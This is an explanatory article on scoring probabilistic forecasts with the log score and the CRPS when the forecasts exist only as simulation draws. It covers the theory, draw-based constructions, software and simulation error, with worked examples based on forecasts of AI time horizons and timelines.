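# Choosing a scoring rule for simulated forecasts of AI progress: the log score and the CRPS

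## Forecasts as probability distributions and the rules that score them

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values that an unknown quantity might take, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next year's inflation or the date of a technical milestone. A scoring rule is a formula that rates the forecast's quality with a single number, based on the forecast and the actual outcome. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method, and economists, epidemiologists and organisers of forecasting tournaments now use it too. The two most popular rules for continuous quantities are the logarithmic score (log score) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Both formulas require a complete probability distribution, but many forecasts exist only as a long list of simulated values, and whoever scores them has to work from that list.

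Forecasts of AI progress are often of this kind. One example is the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model has eight parameters whose exact values nobody knows, such as how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Each run picks a value for every parameter at random and computes the date at which AI can do 99% of AI research and development. A few thousand runs would give a few thousand possible dates. METR's median is mid-2032.

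The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, simulates a larger model in the same way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts of when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance of a date after April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given a speed-up that large by then a probability of under 4%.

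The 4% figure alone doesn't show how bad the forecast was, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. It also doesn't settle whether a rival forecaster did better. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded an earlier scenario of theirs, which was easier because the scenario gave one value for each quantity. They could divide actual progress by predicted progress, which gave a ratio of roughly 65%. That method doesn't work for a distribution, because it doesn't give a single predicted value to divide by.

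### Distributions, draws and posteriors

Our running example is the time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI ability. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. We use the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in hours, so 5 means 32 hours, 6 means 64 hours, and each unit is one doubling. Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time at about four months in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). At that pace, a forecast that misses by one unit is off by about four months of progress.

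Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster believes the log time horizon of the best model on some future date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. This is the forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values. It can be written as a density or as a cumulative distribution function (CDF). The density, $f$, measures how thickly probability is spread around a value, so the chance that the outcome falls in a very short interval is the density there times the interval's length. In the example, $f(5)$ is about 0.40 per doubling and $f(6)$ about 0.24. The CDF, $F(z)$, is the probability of a value at or below $z$. Here $F(5)=0.5$ and $F(6)=0.84$, so the forecaster sees an 84% chance that the time horizon is 64 hours or less.

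A draw is one simulated value from the forecast distribution, and $m$ is the number of draws. The theory of scoring from draws comes mostly from Bayesian statistics, where a forecaster begins with a distribution over the parameters and revises it in the light of data. The revised distribution is the posterior. Write $\theta$ for the parameters (for time horizons, perhaps a growth rate and the typical size of departures from the trend) and $F_c(z\mid\theta)$ for the CDF that the model would imply if $\theta$ were the true value. The forecast distribution is then an average over the posterior:

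$$F_0(z)=\int F_c(z\mid\theta)\,dP_{\text{post}}(\theta)$$

This integral often has no exact solution, so statisticians simulate it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019) sketch the generic algorithm in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*. It starts from an arbitrary parameter value $\theta_0$. At each step $i$, it draws $\theta_i$ from a distribution that depends on $\theta_{i-1}$, then draws a simulated outcome $X_i$ from $F_c(\cdot\mid\theta_i)$. It typically runs for thousands or tens of thousands of steps. The distribution of each $\theta_i$ given $\theta_{i-1}$ is chosen so that in the long run the parameter values follow the posterior. Because each parameter value depends on the previous one, successive draws are correlated, and a thousand of them usually carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

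METR's model has no posterior in this sense. Its runs are independent, and it draws its parameters from triangular distributions (densities that rise linearly to a peak and then fall linearly to zero) over ranges that METR describes as "basically educated guesses". The November forecast came closer, because Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated trajectories that matched the estimated speed-up. The parameter values in those runs are roughly draws from a posterior.

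### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule takes a forecast distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$ and returns a number $S(F,y)$. In most recent work, a lower score is better. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), uses the opposite sign, so a higher score is better, which often causes confusion. A score on one outcome means little, so in practice one averages each forecaster's scores over the same set of outcomes and prefers the forecaster with the lower mean. The comparison is invalid if one forecaster faced easier questions.

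Scoring a set of draws by their average distance from the outcome can reward a forecaster for reporting more certainty than they have. Suppose the forecaster above correctly believes that the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. If the forecaster submits draws from that distribution, their expected distance from the outcome is 1.13 doublings. If the forecaster instead submits draws that all equal 5, the expected distance is 0.80, which is a better score. Squaring the distances widens the gap, with an expected score of 2 for the honest report and 1 for the false one.

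A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Write $S(F,G)$ for the expected score of the forecast $F$ when the outcome really follows the distribution $G$. The rule is proper if

$$S(G,G)\le S(F,G)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F=G$. Forecasters who believe $G$ then expect their best score from reporting $G$. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, tell the history, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950, and John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

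Brier's rule scores forecasts of yes/no events. If the forecast probability is $p$, the score is $(p-1)^2$ when the event happens and $p^2$ when it doesn't.

### The log score

For a continuous quantity, the score $-f(y)$, which rewards the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, is also improper. Gneiting and Raftery explain why, and their argument applies directly to the running example. The honest forecaster expects a density of 0.28 at the outcome. A report that spreads all its probability evenly between 4.5 and 5.5 has a density of 1 inside that range and zero outside. The outcome falls inside 38% of the time, so the overconfident report has an expected density of 0.38 and again scores better on average than the honest one.

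Taking the logarithm repairs the rule. The log score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\ln f(y).$$

The narrow report now has an infinite expected score, because the outcome lands where its density is zero 62% of the time, while the honest report's expected score is 1.42. A gap of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) between two log scores means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density that the other did. Choosing a model's parameters to minimise the mean log score is maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting statistical models. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, also scores forecasts with variants of the log score.

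### The CRPS

The usual citation for the CRPS is Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. A research report three years earlier, Matheson and Winkler's *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), shows how they arrived at it. An experimenter asks a subject for a whole distribution, picks a threshold $z$, and pays the subject by a yes/no rule for the event "the value is at or below $z$". A subject who doesn't know which threshold is coming has to be honest at all of them. But the payment then depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of $z$, so Matheson and Winkler added up the payments over every possible threshold. With Brier's rule as the yes/no rule, and with lower scores better, the result is

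$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}$ is a step function, equal to 0 for thresholds below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards.

Suppose the time horizon turns out to be 64 hours, so $y=6$. The forecast gave a probability of 0.16 that the value would be at or below 4. It was not, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.03. At a threshold of 5, the probability was 0.5 and the score is 0.25. Just below 6, the probability is nearly 0.84 and the score reaches 0.71. From 6 upwards, the value is at or below the threshold, so the score drops to 0.03 and then falls towards zero. The CRPS is the area under the curve of Brier score against threshold, which is 0.60.

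That figure is in doublings, because the CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number, say 5, its CDF is also a step. The gap between the two steps is 1 between 5 and 6 and zero elsewhere, so the score is 1, the absolute error. We can therefore compare a point forecast directly with a full distribution. Here the point forecast scores 1 and the distribution scores 0.60. If the outcome had been 5, the point forecast would have scored 0 and the distribution 0.23.

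There is a second way to write the same score. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from $F$ and $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over them, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the improper rule above, the average distance between the draws and the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between pairs of draws, which makes the rule proper. The honest forecaster's expected score falls from 1.13 to 0.56. The forecast with identical draws has no spread to subtract, so its expected score stays at 0.80.

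The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and needs only a CDF, while the log score needs a density. A finite list of draws has an empirical CDF, but we have to smooth the draws to get a density.

### The cost of using the wrong distribution

For any proper rule, the expected score lost by using $F$ when $G$ is true is the score divergence, $d(F,G)=S(F,G)-S(G,G)$. It is never negative, which is just propriety restated. For the two rules it is

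$$d_{\mathrm{LogS}}(F,G)=\int g(z)\ln\frac{g(z)}{f(z)}\,dz,\qquad d_{\mathrm{CRPS}}(F,G)=\int\big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2\,dz,$$

with $g$ the density of $G$. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of information theory. It compares the densities as a ratio, so it becomes very large where $f$ is close to zero and $g$ is not. The second is the squared gap between two CDFs, and neither CDF ever leaves the range from 0 to 1.

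The two divergences can disagree about which of two errors is worse. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster has the right spread but a mean of 6. Another has the right mean but half the spread. Under the log score, the first forecaster loses 0.50 and the second loses 0.81, so overconfidence is the worse error. Under the CRPS, the first loses 0.27 and the second loses 0.05, so the wrong mean is worse. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with an infinite number of outcomes, so more data would not remove the disagreement.

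Score divergence can measure the loss from approximating a forecast distribution with draws, as well as a forecaster's mistakes. Krüger and colleagues let $F$ be the approximation and $G$ the exact distribution, so the divergence is how much worse the expected score is when $F$ is scored in place of $G$.

### Locality and sensitivity to distance

The log score depends only on the forecast's density at the value that occurred, a property called locality. Probability elsewhere affects the score only indirectly, by leaving less probability to put near the outcome. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under some regularity conditions, every proper rule with this property is the log score, up to a constant factor and a term that depends only on the outcome.

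The CRPS depends on the whole CDF, and it gives credit for probability close to the outcome even if the forecast gave the outcome itself very little. Matheson and Winkler wanted this property, called sensitivity to distance, because they thought density rules "somewhat deficient" for ignoring how much probability lay nearby. Young, in *Scoring Rules*, illustrates the difference with two forecasts of the number of goals in a soccer match. Both gave the same probability to the number that occurred, so their log scores are equal, but one put a good deal of probability on numbers far away and has the worse CRPS.

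The same thing happens with time horizons. In this example the outcome is again 64 hours, and three forecasts each spread their probability evenly, on the log scale, over one of the ranges below.

| Forecast | Where the probability lies | Log score | CRPS (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 to 128 hours | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| B | half on 45 to 91 hours, half on 512 to 1,024 hours | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| C | 69 to 137 hours | infinite | 0.43 |

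The log score ranks A and B equal, since both gave the outcome a density of 0.5. It scores C infinitely worse because C ruled out 64 hours, though C's range began only five hours higher. The CRPS also ranks A first but ranks C above B, because B put half its probability at eight or more times the true value. Some authors have argued for scoring only the density at the outcome, as the log score does, and others for counting distance from the outcome, as the CRPS does. Krüger and colleagues write that the choice "appears ultimately subjective".

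## Computing the two scores from simulation draws

A Bayesian forecasting simulation produces both parameter draws $\theta_i$ and outcome draws $X_i$. A scorer first needs to know which of these the forecaster saved.

If we have the parameter draws and a formula for $F_c$, the distribution that each parameter value implies, we can build a distribution with both a CDF and a density and compute either score. If we have only the outcome draws, the CRPS is still easy to compute, but for the log score we first have to get a density by smoothing the draws or fitting a standard curve to them. A forecaster who saved the parameters can simulate an outcome from each one later, but nobody can recover the parameters from the outcomes, so it is worth asking for the parameter draws.

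Suppose five simulation runs give base-2 log time horizons of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 (2, 4, 8, 32 and 512 hours), and the actual value turns out to be 4 (16 hours). Five draws are far too few for a real forecast, but with so few we can check every number by hand.

### The empirical CDF

The simplest distribution to build from outcome draws is the empirical CDF, which puts a probability of $1/m$ on each draw:

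$$\hat F_m(z)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\{X_i\le z\}.$$

Its CRPS is the area under the squared gap between $\hat F_m$ and the step function at the outcome. Between 1 and 2 the empirical CDF is 0.2 and the step function is 0, so the squared gap is 0.04. It rises to 0.16 between 2 and 3 and to 0.36 between 3 and 4. At 4 the step function jumps to 1, so the squared gap is 0.16 from 4 to 5 and 0.04 from 5 to 9. The last interval is four doublings wide, so the total is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.88 doublings.

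The average-distance form of the CRPS gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat F_m,y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|X_i-y|-\frac1{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m|X_i-X_j|.$$

The draws lie 3, 2, 1, 1 and 5 away from the outcome, an average of 2.4. The distances between the ten pairs of draws add up to 38. The double sum counts every pair twice and includes each draw's zero distance from itself, so it equals 76. Dividing by 25 gives an average distance of 3.04. Half of that is 1.52, so the CRPS is 2.4 − 1.52 = 0.88.

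The double sum has $m^2$ terms, which means 100 million of them for 10,000 draws. Sorting the draws first avoids nearly all of this work. Write $X_{(1)}\le\dots\le X_{(m)}$ for the sorted draws. Then $X_{(i)}$ is the larger member of $i-1$ pairs and the smaller member of $m-i$ pairs, so the sum over pairs adds it $i-1$ times and subtracts it $m-i$ times. In the example this gives $-4\cdot1-2\cdot2+0\cdot3+2\cdot5+4\cdot9=38$, as before. Collecting the terms for each draw leads to a formula with a single sum:

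$$\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat F_m,y)=\frac2{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(X_{(i)}-y\big)\Big(m\,\mathbf 1\{y<X_{(i)}\}-i+\tfrac12\Big).$$

The five terms are 1.5, 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 11, and 11 × 2/25 = 0.88. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, trace the formula to a 1970 paper by Murphy on a discrete forerunner of the CRPS.

The empirical CDF has no density, so it can't give a log score. A density is the slope of the CDF, and the empirical CDF is flat between draws and jumps at each one. At 4 the slope is zero, which would make the log score infinite. At 5, where there is a draw, the jump has no finite slope. More draws wouldn't help, because a continuous outcome almost never lands exactly on a draw. According to *Ensemble forecasts*, a guide to the forecast-scoring Python package scoringrules, a log score requires extra assumptions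 about the distribution's shape at values the simulation did not produce. The remaining three constructions each make such an assumption.

### The kernel density estimate

A kernel density estimate replaces each draw with a small smooth bump and averages the bumps. With normal bumps, the usual choice, the density is

$$\hat f_m(z)=\frac1{m\,h}\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi\!\left(\frac{z-X_i}{h}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $h$, the bandwidth, is the standard deviation of each bump. The log score is then $-\ln\hat f_m(y)$. With a very small bandwidth, this estimate turns back into the empirical CDF and the log score blows up. If we set $h=0.1$ in the example, the outcome is ten standard deviations from the nearest draws and the log score is about 50.

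Most software picks the bandwidth with a rule of thumb from a 1986 book by Bernard Silverman:

$$h=\left(\frac{4\,\hat\sigma^5}{3\,m}\right)^{1/5}\approx1.06\,\hat\sigma\,m^{-1/5},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the draws. For large $m$, this is the bandwidth that minimises the average squared error of the density when the forecast distribution is normal. It shrinks slowly. For a forecast with a standard deviation of one doubling, 10,000 draws give a bandwidth of 0.17 doublings, and a bandwidth a tenth as wide would take 100,000 times as many draws.

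A few extreme draws can inflate the standard deviation and make the bumps too wide. This is a concern for forecasts with long tails, such as Lifland's forecast of the Automated Coder. The common remedy is to replace $\hat\sigma$ with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the draws) divided by 1.34, whenever that is smaller. For a normal distribution the two are about equal. Krüger and colleagues used the standard deviation alone in their 2019 preprint and the smaller of the two in the published paper.

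In the example, the standard deviation is 3.16 and the interquartile range is 3, so the two versions of the rule give bandwidths of 2.43 and 1.72. At the outcome of 4, the log scores are similar, at 2.27 and 2.18. If the outcome had been 14, five doublings above the highest draw, the wider bumps would give a log score of 5.52 and the narrower ones 7.30, so the density at the outcome would differ by a factor of almost six. Jordan and colleagues warn that the log score can depend heavily on the bandwidth when the outcome falls in the tail of the draws. The CRPS computed from the empirical CDF doesn't use a bandwidth.

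The CRPS computed from the kernel density estimate is 0.83 in the example. Krüger and colleagues see little reason to compute it this way, because the empirical CDF is simpler and requires less computation.

### The mixture-of-parameters estimate

If the forecaster saved the parameter draws, we don't need to smooth anything, because each parameter draw already implies a whole distribution. The mixture-of-parameters estimate averages them:

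$$\hat F_m(z)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_c(z\mid\theta_i),\qquad \hat f_m(z)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_c(z\mid\theta_i),$$

with $f_c$ the density of $F_c$. Suppose that in the example the model treats the log time horizon as normal with a standard deviation of 1.5, around a mean that depends on the growth rate. The five parameter draws gave means of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7, and the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 are one random draw from each of these normal distributions. The average of the five densities at 4 is 0.167, so the log score is 1.79.

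This is an average of five bumps, like the kernel density estimate, but the model sets their centres and widths. The kernel estimate puts its last bump at 9 because the last run happened to draw an outcome two doublings above its mean of 7. Krüger and colleagues write that methods that start from outcome draws introduce "more randomness than necessary".

The CRPS of the mixture uses the average-distance form again, with expected distances in place of distances between single draws. When every $F_c$ is normal, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, these have an exact formula. Write $A(\mu,\sigma)$ for the expected absolute value of a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal CDF. Then

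$$A(\mu,\sigma)=\mu\,\big(1-2\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\big)+\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat F_m,y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m A(y-\mu_i,\sigma_i)-\frac1{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m A\!\left(\mu_i-\mu_j,\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

For the five runs this comes to 1.85 − 1.28 = 0.57.

The method works only when $F_c$ has a known formula. Krüger and colleagues found that it has one in the clear majority of the applied work they looked at. The exceptions they name are forecasts of a complicated function of what the model simulates and forecasts of the largest of several simulated quantities. A forecast of the best model's time horizon can easily be the second kind, if the simulation projects each company's models separately and takes the highest. The method works but gains nothing in METR's model of AI research automation, because the parameters fully determine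 the date, so each $F_c$ is a single step and the mixture is identical to the empirical CDF.

### The fitted normal distribution

The crudest construction computes the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the outcome draws and treats the forecast as a normal distribution with those two values. Its log score is

$$-\ln\hat f(y)=\tfrac12\Big(\ln 2\pi+\ln\hat\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}\Big).$$

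Dawid and Sebastiani published the last two terms in the bracket as a scoring rule in 1999. For a forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is $\ln\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. The $\ln2\pi$ term and the factor of one half are the same for every forecast, so the log score of a normal fitted to each forecaster's draws ranks forecasters in the same order as the Dawid-Sebastiani score of those draws.

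A scorer who uses this method may report a log score, but the score depends only on the mean and variance of the draws. The five draws have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8 (dividing by $m$, as the equivalence requires), so the log score at the outcome of 4 is $\tfrac12(1.84+2.08+0)=1.96$. A second forecaster, with half the draws at 1.17 and half at 6.83, has the same mean and variance and so also gets 1.96, even though none of those draws lies within 2.8 doublings of the outcome. The CRPS from the empirical CDF does distinguish the two, giving 0.88 for the first forecaster and 1.41 for the second.

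The Dawid-Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, since any distribution with the right mean and variance does as well as the true one. Krüger and colleagues consider the fitted normal tolerable for log scores because it is equivalent to this score, as long as researchers know what they are computing. The fitted normal is harder to defend for the CRPS, because the empirical CDF uses the same draws and makes no assumption about shape.

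### Computing cost

The table lists Krüger and colleagues' upper bounds on how the computation for each construction grows with the number of draws, along with the scores for the example.

| Construction | What it needs | Work for the CRPS | Work for the log score | CRPS in the example | Log score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical CDF | outcome draws | $m\log m$ | no log score | 0.88 | none |
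| Kernel density estimate | outcome draws, a bandwidth | $m^2$ | $m$ | 0.83 | 2.18 |
| Mixture-of-parameters estimate | parameter draws, a formula for $F_c$ | $m^2$ | $m$ | 0.57 | 1.79 |
| Fitted normal | outcome draws | $m$ | $m$ | 0.66 | 1.96 |

Fitting the normal requires only the mean and standard deviation of the draws. Each score then takes the same short calculation for any number of draws.

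In practice, only the two $m^2$ entries take enough computing time to matter. With 10,000 draws, the empirical CDF takes around 130,000 steps, mostly for sorting, while the mixture takes 100 million evaluations of $A$ for every question in the test set. As an efficient alternative, Krüger and colleagues recommend computing the area under the squared gap numerically, from the mixture's CDF on a grid of thresholds. Another option is thinning, which means keeping, say, every tenth parameter draw, but they consider it justified only when the scorer wants a small sample and uses the mixture-of-parameters estimate.

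All four rows are for the same forecast and outcome, yet the CRPS ranges from 0.57 to 0.88. If one forecaster is scored with a mixture and another with an empirical CDF, part of the difference in their scores may come from the method. The choice of method matters much less with many draws. In an example with US economic growth, Jordan and colleagues ran 20,000 iterations and scored forecasts for the four quarters of 2014. The empirical CDF and the mixture gave CRPS values within 0.011 of each other, and the kernel estimate and the mixture gave log scores within 0.04. More draws don't remove the fitted normal's error, though, unless the forecast distribution is normal.

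### Software

The standard tool is scoringRules, a package for the statistical language R. *Scoring Rules for Parametric and Simulated Distribution Forecasts* (Jordan, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) documents its defaults. For outcome draws, `crps_sample` uses the empirical CDF and the sorted-draws calculation unless the user asks for a kernel estimate. `logs_sample` always uses a kernel density estimate with normal bumps, and its default bandwidth is the version of Silverman's rule that uses the interquartile range. With the five draws and an outcome of 4, `crps_sample` returns 0.88 and `logs_sample` returns 2.18. The package can't build a mixture-of-parameters estimate for every model, but if each $F_c$ is normal, the user can pass the means and standard deviations to its functions for mixtures of normals.

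Jordan and colleagues released version 1.1.3 in September 2024, and it was still the current version on CRAN, the main repository of R packages, in late October 2026. In July 2026 they corrected the Dawid-Sebastiani score for the log-logistic family of distributions in their development copy, without changing the version number.

The closest Python equivalent has almost the same name, scoringrules, without the capital R. Zanetta and Allen (2024), in *scoringrules documentation*, describe a package that works with the numerical libraries NumPy, JAX and PyTorch. Allen is also an author of the R package. scoringrules' *API reference* lists a counterpart for each of the R functions that a scorer of draws is likely to need:

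| Task | R: scoringRules | Python: scoringrules |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS from outcome draws | `crps_sample` | `crps_ensemble` |
| Log score from outcome draws | `logs_sample` | `logs_ensemble` |
| Dawid-Sebastiani score from outcome draws | `dss_sample` | `dssuv_ensemble` |
| CRPS of a mixture of normals | `crps_mixnorm` | `crps_mixnorm` |
| Log score of a mixture of normals | `logs_mixnorm` | `logs_mixnorm` |

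The Python CRPS function also sorts the draws by default, and scoringrules offers a "fair" option that corrects for a small number of draws. Both packages let the user choose the bandwidth for the log score. Different default bandwidths would give different scores, so anyone comparing log scores from two packages should set the bandwidth by hand.

Some forecasters weight their runs unequally, for example to favour those that best match recent data. In both languages, the CRPS functions for draws accept these weights, but the log score functions for draws do not. Users can instead get a weighted kernel density estimate from the mixture functions by passing the draws as the means, the bandwidth as every standard deviation, and the weights as the mixture weights.

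Among the smaller Python tools, scores now also sorts the draws to compute the CRPS faster, according to its *Release Notes (What's New)*. PyPI (2026), the Python package index, lists torch-crps, which computes the CRPS in PyTorch and released version 2.1.3 in May 2026. Users may want to check which construction a tool uses before trusting its output. For example, Jordan and colleagues noted in 2018 that the Model Evaluation Tools, a software suite for checking weather forecasts, computed the CRPS of a set of draws by fitting a normal distribution to them.

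## Why simulation error hurts the log score more than the CRPS

Whichever construction a scorer uses, the score belongs to an approximation $\hat F_m$ built from $m$ draws, while the forecaster's real distribution is $F_0$. Krüger and colleagues call a construction consistent for a given scoring rule if the score divergence between the two goes to zero as the number of draws grows:

$$d_S(\hat F_m,F_0)\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty.$$

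An approximation $\hat F_m$ is consistent if, as $m$ grows, its expected score would approach that of the exact forecast if outcomes followed $F_0$. Because $\hat F_m$ depends on random draws, the definition requires this to happen with probability one.

Consistency doesn't depend on whether $F_0$ is a good forecast. If $F_0$ is bad, the score of a consistent construction converges to the bad forecast's score. An inconsistent one can even score better by luck, for example by widening a forecast that was too narrow. Krüger and colleagues think the remedy for a bad $F_0$ is to improve the model.

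### The CRPS loses one part in *m*

Suppose the draws are independent, and fix a threshold $z$. Each draw falls at or below $z$ with probability $F_0(z)$, so the empirical CDF at $z$ is the share of successes in $m$ independent trials. It is right on average, and its variance is $F_0(z)(1-F_0(z))/m$. Since the CRPS divergence adds up the squared gaps between the two CDFs, its expected value is this variance summed over all thresholds:

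$$\mathbb E\,d_{\mathrm{CRPS}}(\hat F_m,F_0)=\frac1m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}F_0(z)\big(1-F_0(z)\big)\,dz.$$

The integral equals $\tfrac12\mathbb E|X-X'|$, half the average distance between two independent draws. This is because the distance between two draws is the length of the interval of thresholds between them, and a given threshold $z$ lies in that interval with probability $2F_0(z)(1-F_0(z))$.

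Half the average distance is also the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast, because when the outcome is itself a draw from $F_0$, the average-distance form of the CRPS becomes $\mathbb E|X-X'|-\tfrac12\mathbb E|X-X'|$. So when the forecast is right, scoring $m$ draws instead of the exact distribution raises the expected CRPS by exactly $1/m$ of its value. For a standard normal forecast, the expected CRPS is $1/\sqrt\pi=0.564$, so the excess is $0.564/m$, or about 0.0006 with 1,000 draws.

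Meteorologists know the same result from forecasts whose draws are a few dozen runs of a weather model. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, gives the factor as $1+1/m$ for the CRPS and several other scores. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, proved the general formula for draws that are exchangeable but not necessarily independent. Exchangeable means that shuffling the draws would not change their joint distribution. They also note that the excess doesn't depend on the outcome. For a standard normal forecast, it averages $0.564/m$ whether the outcome lands in the middle of the forecast or four standard deviations away.

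Correlated MCMC draws are not exchangeable. The empirical CDF is still right on average, but it usually varies more, so the formula needs a smaller effective number of draws in place of $m$.

The excess matters when there are very few draws. It is proportional to the forecast's spread, so a forecaster can reduce it by submitting draws that are too close together. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods...* (2026) warns that the ordinary sample CRPS rewards overconfidence for this reason. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and each forecaster may submit ten independent draws, draws with a standard deviation of 0.83 get the best expected score. With 1,000 draws, the best standard deviation is 0.998, so the incentive nearly disappears. The "fair" CRPS removes the excess by dividing the sum of distances between draws by $m(m-1)$ instead of $m^2$,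 but it is unbiased only if the draws are independent.

So far this is about the average over many simulations. On one question, one simulation can still give a score that is too high or too low, but there is a limit to how wrong it can be:

$$\big|\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat F_m,y)-\mathrm{CRPS}(F_0,y)\big|\le 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big|\hat F_m(z)-F_0(z)\big|\,dz.$$

The CRPS integrates the squared gap between the forecast's CDF and the step function $\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}$ over all thresholds $z$. Replacing the exact CDF $F_0$ with the empirical CDF $\hat F_m$ of $m$ draws changes the squared gap at each threshold by $(\hat F_m-F_0)(\hat F_m+F_0-2\cdot\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\})$. The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so the simulation error in the CRPS is at most $2\int|\hat F_m-F_0|\,dz$. This limit doesn't depend on the outcome $y$, so it holds however extreme the outcome is. For 1,000 draws from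 a standard normal, it averages about 0.08.

### The log score depends on a ratio of densities

The log score has no such limit, because its divergence depends on the ratio $f_0/\hat f_m$, which grows without bound as $\hat f_m$ approaches zero.

An approximation that matches a standard normal forecast, except that it has no probability above 3, misses 0.13% of the forecast's probability. Its CRPS divergence is about 0.000005, negligible next to the expected CRPS of 0.564, but its log score divergence is infinite.

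A kernel estimate with normal bumps never reaches zero, but it gets close very quickly beyond the largest draw. At a distance $d$ above that draw, the draw's own bump gives a log score of

$$\ln\!\big(m\,h\sqrt{2\pi}\big)+\frac{d^2}{2h^2}.$$

For 1,000 standard normal draws, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.27, so the second term is about $7d^2$. The exact log score rises by 3.5 between an outcome of 3 and an outcome of 4. If the largest draw is at 3, the kernel estimate's log score rises by about 7 over the same range. Beyond the largest draw, the bandwidth determines how fast the estimated density falls, and the forecast's real tail has no influence on that rate.

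Hall (1987), in *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation*, found that the tails of both the kernel and the unknown density strongly affect a kernel estimate's divergence under the log score, even with a very large number of draws. For some forecasts, a kernel estimate with normal bumps has infinite divergence for every number of draws $m$. One example is Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with a finite mean and an infinite variance. The log score of the kernel estimate grows with the square of the outcome, and the average squared outcome is infinite, so the divergence is infinite too. The CRPS divergence of the empirical CDF from the same draws still shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

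### A worked example with an outcome of 4

Suppose a forecast of the log time horizon, measured in doublings from its median, is standard normal, and the outcome is 4, which means a time horizon 16 times the median. If the forecast were right, an outcome at least this high would occur about once in 32,000 questions, so the forecast was probably too narrow or badly centred. The exact log score is $\tfrac12\ln2\pi+8=8.92$, and the exact CRPS is 3.436.

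If we replace the forecast with 1,000 independent draws and use a kernel estimate with a bandwidth of 0.27, the estimated density at 4 depends almost entirely on the position of the largest draw. The table gives both scores for several such positions, with the other 999 draws spread as expected.

| Largest draw | Share of simulations where the largest draw is lower | Log score, kernel estimate | CRPS, empirical CDF |
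|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 26% | 13.3 | 3.439 |
| 3.2 | 50% | 10.8 | 3.435 |
| 3.4 | 71% | 8.9 | 3.433 |
| 3.8 | 93% | 6.7 | 3.430 |
| Exact forecast | | 8.92 | 3.436 |

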